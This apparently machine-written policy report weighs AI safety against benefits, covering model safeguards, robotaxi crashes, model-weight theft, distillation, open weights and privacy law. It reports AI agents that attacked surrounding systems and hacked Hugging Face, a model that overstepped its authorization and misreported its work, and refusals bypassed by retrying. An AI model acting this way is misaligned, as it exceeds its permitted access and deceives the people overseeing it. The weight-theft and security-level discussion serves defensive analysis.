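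OpenAI used the time to strengthen Astra's safeguards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests based on the July hack, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own results, from simulations, and Rodriguez reported that outside testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, which is a reason not to rely on the results too heavily.

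The limits on Astra's cyber features have lasted longest. At first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced ones, and other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had stricter safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that they could constrain some research into software flaws. OpenAI is working to let more vetted specialists use versions with fewer restrictions, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

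Defenders outside the programme lose most from these limits, because they could otherwise use the same abilities to find and repair flaws like the one in Brotli. Criminals can still exploit the flaws these defenders don't find, so the limits harm security as well as help it. Whether the harm is larger than the benefit depends on how many attackers would get equally good help elsewhere, and OpenAI's figures are not enough to determine that.

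OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. The company was unhappy with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If OpenAI had released the model in October, customers would have had it for roughly two and a half to seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it.

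Users had good alternatives in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and launched at a lower price. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on that index, up from about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, and the average cost of a task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. Fable 5.2 still led with 65. Customers who were free to switch therefore lost little, while OpenAI spent several weeks selling a model that its rivals had surpassed in some respects.

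### Growth, use and trust

AI companies were growing very fast before these incidents. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Its finance chief said that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024.

Investors continued to back OpenAI in the months that followed. In November, after all the events in the table, Bloomberg reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The incidents may still have hurt the company. Bloomberg had reported a target of about $1.4 trillion in late September, and OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing until 2027. But valuations depend on interest rates, competition and expected profits as well as safety, so they are only a rough guide to how customers responded.

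Surveys suggest that people will use AI without trusting it. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, people now used AI more but trusted it less and worried about it more.

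The Pew Research Center found the same pattern in the United States. By early 2025, 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023. In June 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

These surveys were done before the 2026 incidents, so they can't show whether the incidents drove anyone away. The September 2026 polls that Townhall cited found strong fear of superintelligence, but people can fear a future system and still use a present one. A person can check a chatbot's draft before sending it, and may have little to lose if it is wrong. Trust probably matters more for agents, which are useful largely because nobody has to check each step.

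In every row of the table, a government order or the developer's own decision held the model back. No case involved customers refusing an available model. This supports part of the commercial reading, in which distrust keeps products off the market. Regulators removed a product they distrusted, and OpenAI cancelled a model whose faults would have annoyed paying customers as well as endangered other people. The evidence that buyers punish unsafe developers is much weaker.

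The record does not show that anyone lost a long-term benefit of AI. The suspended model came back, a better one replaced the cancelled one, and training resumed. A month's delay to a treatment matters a great deal to some patients, but the treatment still becomes available. The record only indirectly supports the moderate reading, that safety work makes lasting benefits more likely. The July hack is evidence that developers can lose control of current models, which is relevant to P, but growing sales are not evidence about whether a more capable model would do irreversible damage.

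### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis allow a comparison over a longer period, because two companies were offering similar services in San Francisco when one of them had a serious accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide, recalled 950 cars to change their software, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

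| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles by October 2023 | About 5 million | About 7 million |
| Crash record at the time, by the company's own analysis | Fewer than half as many collisions as human ride-hail drivers, over its first million miles | About 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, over 7.1 million miles |
| Californian permits | The state suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 | It kept its permits, and the state allowed paid rides in Los Angeles from March 2024 |
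| Scale in 2026 | No robotaxi service | More than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets |

The crash figures cannot show which company was safer, because Cruise counted all collisions and compared itself with ride-hail drivers, while Waymo counted injuries and used a different human benchmark. Neither had driven far enough to estimate a death rate. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even an ordinary human driver would probably not have killed anyone in 5 or 7 million miles.

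The evidence on Waymo is now stronger. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. About 80% of the crashes reported there in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

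### What else differed between the two firms

Cruise failed partly because, after the crash, its staff did not tell regulators plainly that the car had dragged the woman. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with a federal agency and paid a $500,000 fine. If it had disclosed everything on the first day, it might have kept its permits or regained them sooner.

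Cruise was also a younger company trying to expand quickly. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, four years before Cruise existed. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, Californian officials had already asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise later acknowledged that remote staff helped its cars every four to five miles. This suggests that the cars were not ready for the expansion Cruise had planned, though the figure is hard to judge without a comparable one for Waymo, which also uses remote staff.

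Alphabet, which owns Waymo, could afford larger losses than General Motors, which owned Cruise. Alphabet had the profits from Google's advertising business, while carmaking has much thinner margins. When General Motors gave up on robotaxis, more than a year after the crash, it cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Ford and Volkswagen had shut down their own driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident. General Motors might therefore have closed Cruise eventually even with a clean safety record.

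Two companies are too few to separate these causes. But the crash and the concealment very likely made a difference, since Cruise lost its permits and more than a year of progress because of them, just as Waymo was expanding. This fits the commercial reading if safety includes being honest with regulators after something goes wrong.

Cruise's accident did no lasting damage to demand for its rival, Waymo. Distrust of the dengue vaccine in the Philippines spread to other medicines, but Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. A robotaxi company can grow for years by serving the minority who are willing to ride, even when most people don't trust the technology. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that only 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving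 car to carry them, and that about six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

The rest of the population can still slow the spread of robotaxis through politics. Some officials in San Diego objected to Waymo's arrival and asked the state for more power over where its cars may go. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that the finance chief of the ride-hailing company Lyft expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to become a large business. He cited hardware, regulation and operational problems, along with a public backlash against AI over data centres and job losses. Better crash figures would do little to remove most of these obstacles.

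Passengers in San Francisco could switch to Waymo when Cruise stopped, but those in Houston could not. Cruise had only just opened there, and Waymo did not start carrying the public until 2026. That delay of more than two years is much longer than any in the table of AI models. If Waymo's injury figures had applied in Houston, the delay probably led to some avoidable injuries, though a small early fleet would not have prevented many.

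Waymo has since had to withdraw part of its own service. FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reported that the company took its cars off all American freeways in November 2026 after a number of traffic incidents, though it kept testing there with trained specialists. Riders lost some faster routes, but Waymo continued to carry passengers on other roads and let teenagers ride alone in more cities.

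## Why would the theft of AI models put the benefits at risk?

Anthropic was able to switch Fable 5 off in June and later repair its safeguards because every copy ran on computers that the company or its partners controlled. It couldn't have done either to a stolen copy. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it without its developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer may never find out.

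Stealing a model is also far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

A thief with harmful aims could use a stolen model to cause a disaster that the developer's safeguards would have prevented. This risk lowers P, the chance of avoiding irreversible loss. Theft can also shorten the leading developer's head start, leaving it less time to work on safety before someone else builds the same thing.

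RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Nobody has traced a disaster to either leak, but both models were weak by today's standards, so these cases provide little evidence of what would follow the theft of a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra.

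### What a theft does to an eight-month lead

Suppose that a developer is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and that both advance at the same speed. (American models have led Chinese ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress.) The developer can give up eight months of progress before the rival draws level. If it reduces its speed by a fraction s for T months, it gives up s × T months of progress, so the largest reduction it can afford is

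s = L / T

where L is its lead in months. Now suppose that the rival steals the developer's newest model and the lead falls to two months.

| Way of slowing down | With an eight-month lead | With a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 8 months | 2 months |
| Half speed | 16 months | 4 months |
| Steady slowdown over two years | 33% slower | 8% slower |

Before the theft, the developer could stop for eight months without falling behind. Afterwards it could stop for only two, a reduction of three-quarters. A developer that insists on keeping a one-month lead loses an even larger share, because the time it could stop falls from seven months to one.

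The value of the lost months depends on how much each month of safety work raises P. Suppose that eight months of safety work during a complete stop would raise P from 0.90 to 0.92, and that each month contributes equally. Two months would raise it only to 0.905. If V, the value of the benefits, falls by 1% for each year of delay, the expected benefit rises by about 1.5% with an eight-month lead and 0.4% with a two-month lead. If V falls by 5% a year, stopping lowers the expected benefit in both cases, so the developer has no reason to stop even with the longer lead. Someone who thinks delay reduces the benefits that quickly should worry about theft mainly because of misuse.

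OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 would fit within even a two-month lead, but the many years of slowdown Lifland wants wouldn't fit within an eight-month lead. So when one developer slows down alone, theft matters most for plans that would use between two and eight months of its lead.

The example leaves a gap of two months, rather than none, because stolen weights don't include the staff, chips and methods needed to build the next model, so the thief may fall behind again. But methods can leak too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research ideas. Copying a frontier model's weights is easier to notice because they fill terabytes of storage.

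### Does security come before safety?

Miles Brundage argues in *Why Security Comes First* that protecting AI from theft and tampering is the highest priority in AI policy, more urgent even than preventing accidents. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote the essay shortly before President Trump's second term began.

Part of his case is about timing. Experts thought that laboratories, even if they tried hard, were years away from being able to keep out a country like China or Russia, and models were improving much faster than that. He also thinks safety work can wait more easily than security work, because a reasonably safe model can help researchers make the next one safer. Building secure chips and data centres or arranging security clearances takes longer than the gap between one model and the next.

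This is a good reason to start the slow projects early, but a weaker one to put off safety research, because the plan depends on the first model being safe enough to trust with the work, and researchers must establish that first. AI can also speed up parts of security, as it did when OpenAI's agents searched the company's defences for weaknesses.

Brundage next argues that other measures depend on security, because nobody can govern a technology that can't be kept in one place, or control it while strangers tamper with it. This is convincing for rules about who may use a model, since a thief will ignore them. It is less convincing for alignment, because a model that pursues the wrong aims is also dangerous in its developer's hands. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July without anyone having stolen a model.

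He also argues that companies have poor incentives to protect their models. A company with lax security may not notice a theft, or may keep quiet about it, so it is rarely penalized. Most of the harm falls on other people, while the company pays for better protection and may lose ground to competitors. Developers do have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying an expensive model, but not to prevent harm to others, such as a hospital attacked with a stolen model. Bengio makes much the same argument about safety, so poor incentives alone aren't a reason to put security ahead of safety. Brundage believes the incentives are worse for security, but admits that he hasn't compared the two properly.

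He concedes that stronger security will sometimes cause delays, and that in practice developers should work on safety and security at the same time. If his point is that security work can't wait, the argument is sound, but it doesn't show that developers can put off safety work.

### How secure are the laboratories?

RAND's study provides the usual scale for measuring security against theft. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

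| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
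| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in commercial use, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because an attacker who can't get past the software defenses may still be able to bribe an employee.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Work towards it has begun. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements for data centres.

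Laboratories reveal much less about the level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives her own estimate because the information isn't public. When Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the new measures mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers, which is closest to SL3. In its safety framework from the same year, Google DeepMind recommends RAND's levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, which is different from claiming to have reached them.

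The higher security levels would change how laboratories work. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that restricted software for using the weights would ease the conflict. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from thinking SL3 is enough against any attacker to thinking no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. If either of those views is right, the most disruptive measures would achieve little.

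Protecting research ideas interferes even more with daily work. The top security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Safety researchers would presumably face many of the same restrictions, so heavy security could slow safety research even though it is supposed to give that research more time.

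### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can use distillation to narrow the gap without breaking into anything. It collects many answers from a stronger model and trains a weaker one on them. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee. These are accusations by competitors, who benefit if people attribute Chinese progress to copying.

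Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an idea of how much ability distillation can transfer. It compares DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, with smaller models trained on R1's answers. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. The largest distilled model, which uses nearly as many weights as R1 at any one time, scored 62.1%, and the smallest scored 33.8%.

From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a follower's computing needs severalfold. It probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-weight developers face. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, but *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that training on another model's answers has often made the weaker model worse.

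A developer can't hide its model's answers from rivals the way it hides the weights, because it sells the answers. It can close suspicious accounts or offer its best model only to selected customers. Restricting the model preserves more of the developer's lead, but it also keeps honest users from the benefits, much as the limits on Astra's cyber features do. This lowers A, the share of the benefits that people can use, to protect P.

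### The case for letting models spread

Many people think powerful models should spread. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the advantages of open weights. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for the computing power. They can also depend on it, because the developer can't change or withdraw it. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June would have kept an open-weight model throughout. Open-weight models are better than any closed model at letting people keep a benefit once they have it.

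Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. An attacker may not even need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

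*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that keeping the best models in a few hands makes misuse harder but gives those few people an advantage they could use to take over a democracy. It argues that the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government all need strong AI to hold officials to account. The essay says AI is likely to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, but expresses less confidence about biological weapons. It calls for narrow restrictions that address measurable risks.

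These are good reasons for wide access, but they don't justify tolerating theft. The essay defends access to models that developers run and monitor. In its example, a North Korean intelligence officer might risk a refusal from an American model but not detection. Monitoring deters him only if he has no copy of the model to run himself, so preventing theft makes it safer to sell a model to a billion people. A theft might not spread power widely anyway, since the thief has little reason to share. Keeping control of a model conflicts much more directly with releasing its weights, which gives access to everyone, including people whom monitoring would have deterred.

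### How long does secrecy help?

Guarding a secret model does little to prevent misuse once anyone can download an equally capable one. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier closed models, using an index that combines many tests. The open-weight models were four months behind on average, or six by a stricter standard for catching up. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

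The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models is probably larger than public tests show. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that are not public, and the leading laboratories don't release all of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the real gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the strongest closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months as of October. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even so, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000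 per attack.

If open-weight developers keep up this pace, protecting a dangerous model's weights stops the same ability from becoming widely available for about six months. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Six months is enough to write and distribute many software patches, though some hospitals will be slow to install them. If a defence takes two years to build, as protection against an engineered virus might, the delay covers only a quarter of that time.

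The delay could grow. Some of the progress of open-weight models may come from distillation, so tighter access to closed models might slow that progress. Developers could also stop publishing their weights, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases.

Security can protect a head start for longer than it can prevent misuse, because each new model gives the leader a new advantage. The lag figures may also understate what a thief would gain, since they are usually measured from a model's release. A laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a thief who stole it at the start of that period would gain those months too.

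## Does protecting privacy help or hinder the use of AI?

Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the people whose medical records or private messages were used to train it. Protecting their privacy can either increase or reduce access to AI's benefits. Without that protection, patients who fear exposure may withhold their records, avoid tests or refuse a service, which leaves less data for medical and scientific AI. But privacy rules also cost money to follow, and they can stop hospitals and companies from combining data that would be more useful together. Both effects mainly change A, the share of the benefits that people can and do use. Any delay also lowers V, the value of the benefits.

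Most of the careful studies are about hospital records, genetic tests and phone apps rather than AI. They are still relevant, because those technologies also depend on people being willing to share personal data.

### American health records

By 2005 only 41% of American hospitals had a basic electronic system for patient records. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2008) examined 2,910 hospitals to find out whether state privacy laws were part of the reason. About half of the states restricted hospitals from disclosing patients' information without permission. Miller and Tucker estimate that these laws reduced adoption of these systems by 24%.

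States with such laws also tend to be richer and more populous, so a simple comparison could mislead. Miller and Tucker therefore used only the differences in law that public attitudes to privacy could explain. They measured those attitudes by how many residents had joined the national do-not-call list and by opposition to national identity cards. This method works only if the attitudes affect hospitals solely through the law. That is doubtful, because privacy-minded patients might have objected to electronic records even without the laws, in which case the 24% figure would overstate the laws' effect.

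The evidence on neighbouring hospitals is more convincing. Electronic records are more useful to a hospital when others nearby can receive them. One hospital's adoption raised the probability that a neighbour would adopt by about 7% in states without a privacy law, but made almost no difference in states with such a law. The laws also had no clear effect on the adoption of software that is equally useful whether or not other hospitals have it. The laws probably slowed the adoption of electronic records by making them harder to exchange.

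A later study, *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016), found that privacy rules can help the spread of health information exchanges, which let otherwise unconnected hospitals and clinics share patients' records. It compared American healthcare markets every six months from 2004 to 2009. Privacy laws alone reduced the number of exchanges. Incentives alone, usually public funding, brought no measurable gain. Only states that combined incentives with a requirement for patients' consent saw a net increase. Simmons (2016), in *Researchers Find Privacy Regulation Can Improve, Rather Than Impair, Technology Adoption*, reports that this combination raised a market's likelihood of having a working exchange by 11%.

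Both studies found that privacy laws without funding held back sharing, so they disagree less than their headline findings suggest. A hospital pays to collect consent and change its software, while much of the reassurance goes to patients. Public money covers the hospital's costs, and consent addresses objections that might otherwise stop the project. Exchanges in states with both funding and consent requirements reported fewer problems with privacy concerns. Miller and Tucker also averaged over laws of very different strength, so the effect of any helpful kind would have been hard to detect. However, the result for combining funding with consent requirements is less certain than it looks, because states that pass both may simply be keener on sharing records.

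The effect of privacy laws on genetic testing for cancer risk also depended on the kind of law. Miller and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, used survey answers from 81,543 Americans in 2000, 2005 and 2010. Laws that required informed consent lowered the share of people who had taken a test by 0.45 percentage points, partly because fewer hospitals then offered one. Laws that let people control who could later see their results raised the share by 0.37 points. Laws against genetic discrimination had no measurable effect.

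These effects are huge given that only 0.54% of people, or roughly 440 in the whole sample, had taken a test. The benefit of giving people control over their results also disappears when those laws are analysed alone. Miller and Tucker argue that this is because states often had consent laws too, which hid the benefit. HIV testing provides firmer evidence that privacy encourages people to get tested. General health privacy laws were associated with a rise of 2.4 percentage points in HIV testing, from a much higher base of about 35%.

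### England's care.data and what followed

In 2013 England's National Health Service (NHS) announced care.data, a plan to copy records from family doctors into a national database for research and planning. Patients could opt out. About 700,000 asked the NHS not to pass their data on, according to The Conversation. ITPro's *NHS axes care.data scheme* reports more than a million opt-outs. The body that held the data ignored those requests until April 2016. The NHS closed the programme that summer without having uploaded any family doctors' records.

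Writing for Understanding Patient Data, which works on public trust in health data, an adviser to the programme blamed poor communication, an unclear opt-out and weak governance. The programme's advisory group began work two months after the launch. The national opt-out replaced the old arrangements in 2018, and the NHS set up the advisory group for it a year in advance.

The NHS was better prepared when it announced another central collection of family doctors' records in 2021, but many patients objected again. Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* reports that about 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June. The NHS postponed that scheme too. By November 2024, 3.6 million people, or 5.4% of registered patients, had opted out, according to NHS England.

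Losing 5.4% of records would do little harm to most medical AI if the missing patients resembled everyone else. A model that could have learned from 1,000 cases of a rare disease would still have about 946. The danger is that the missing patients differ, and Tazare (2024) points out that researchers can't investigate this properly because the people who opted out are no longer in the data. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) argues that opt-outs have had no material effect, since researchers would have publicised any harm they found in the national pandemic dataset. But researchers may miss a bias caused by records they can't see, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence.

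Cancelling the collections harmed research far more than the opt-outs did, because it withheld everyone's records, including those of people who were happy to share. A stronger opt-out might have saved the collections. Many people who opt out aren't hostile to research or technology. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 42% of those who had opted out supported using patient data to develop digital tools, compared with 35% of everyone surveyed.

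The same problem has since affected an AI project. Researchers trained a model called Foresight to predict future illnesses, using records from 57 million people in England with names and other identifying details removed. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after doctors' representatives objected that practices had shared the data for research on Covid-19 and did not know it was being used to train AI.

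### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and new releases fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of use, so the larger loss came from apps that developers never launched. Some of those would have become popular, though nobody could have predicted which. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps.

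The study has no control group, because the law affected developers everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of those from six countries outside the EU. Another possible cause, according to a reply from the University of Oxford (2022), is that Google was removing apps that were outdated or that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps vanished on a single day almost two months before the law applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop.

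Janßen and colleagues partly address this. They found that the apps most likely to disappear were those that asked for sensitive data and those that developers had rarely updated, and they took this as a sign that the law was responsible. But Google's clear-out would have removed the same apps. Their evidence on new apps is better, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. The fall began before May 2018, which could mean that developers were preparing for the law or that the market was becoming crowded.

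Another study of Apple's store, *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market*, found signs of the opposite effect. After the law took effect, apps from outside the EU took a larger share of places in European top-app charts. The shift was greater for free apps, for types of app that need a lot of data and in countries where people care most about privacy. The study's explanation is that a common legal standard reassured people about unfamiliar foreign developers. Because the number of chart places is fixed, however, a gain for foreign apps doesn't show that people used more apps in total.

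The wider evidence on GDPR leans towards harm to innovation and competition. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and found a modest gain in data protection alongside less start-up activity, less innovation and more concentrated markets. One of the starker estimates, from the journal *Marketing Science* as reported by AdExchanger, is that investment in European start-ups fell 36% relative to start-ups elsewhere. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and data protection officers over many customers. If AI follows the same pattern, strict privacy rules could further concentrate the industry in a few big developers, which also hold the most personal data.

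### AI services that regulators stopped or delayed

Regulators have used privacy law against AI services. In the best-known case, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023 after an order from the Garante, the country's data protection authority. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data and didn't check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' conversation titles and payment details.

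| Service and place | Main concern | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Training data, children's access and a leak | 31 March to 28 April 2023, four weeks | OpenAI explained its use of data, let people object to training and asked users to confirm their age |
| Google's chatbot Bard in the EU | The Irish regulator had not seen Google's privacy assessment | Mid-June to 13 July 2023, about four weeks | Google gave users more information and control |
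| Meta's training on Europeans' public posts | Use of the posts without asking people first | 14 June 2024 to 27 May 2025, over 11 months | Meta gave clearer notice and a simpler way to object |
| DeepSeek's chatbot in Italy | Unclear collection of data and storage in China | From 30 January 2025, with no end date in the order | The company had told the Garante that European law did not apply to it |
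| New downloads of DeepSeek in South Korea | Transfers of users' data abroad without consent | 15 February to 28 April 2025, ten weeks | DeepSeek revised its privacy policy |
| xAI's chatbot Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia | Sexualised images of real people without their consent | From 10–11 January 2026, 12 days in Malaysia and about three weeks in Indonesia | The company promised stronger safeguards |

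Most of these interruptions lasted weeks, like the suspension of Fable 5, and ended after the company changed its notices, settings or safeguards. None required a developer to rebuild a model from scratch. Meta's delay, the longest that has ended, affected what its models could learn from European posts, but people in Europe could use other companies' chatbots throughout. The order against DeepSeek covered the company's own service, but DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so Italians could still use them on their own computers or through another provider without sending any data to China.

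Italy's ban on ChatGPT briefly reduced programmers' output. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time, so many users had probably regained access. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of how a ban would affect output if people obeyed it.

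Public orders also record only part of the delay. A company that expects trouble with a regulator can leave a feature out of its European product without saying why, and a hospital can turn down an AI tool after its lawyers read the contract. Nobody has a good count of these decisions, and they could add up to more than all the cases in the table.

### Learning from data without exposing people

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without patients' records leaving the hospital. A central server sends a copy of the model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and returns only the changed weights. The server averages the changes, usually counting larger hospitals more heavily, and sends out the improved model for another round. Sheller and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, tested this on brain scans from ten institutions, and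 the shared model reached 99% of the quality of one trained on all the scans in one place. The gap can be larger when hospitals have very different patients or scanners. Federated learning also doesn't guarantee privacy by itself, because an attacker who sees the changed weights can sometimes reconstruct parts of the patient data.

Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. At each step of training, the program works out how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. Suppose that D and D′ are two sets of data that differ by one person's record, M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

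Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 2, one person's record can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, leaving δ aside. At ε = 8 the limit is almost 3,000 times, which is a weak promise on paper, although known attacks usually learn much less than the limit allows. De and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 81.4% at ε = 8 on a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten types, where ordinary training easily passes 95%. Google's VaultGemma, a small language model from 2025 with ε of about 2, performed roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Accuracy usually suffers most for small groups, because noise hides rare patterns first.

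Five years is a large setback, but developers rarely have to accept all of it. They can train on public text without noise and add it only when the model learns from sensitive records, which loses far less accuracy. Hospitals can also combine the two methods, so that the records never leave the building and the changed weights reveal little about them.

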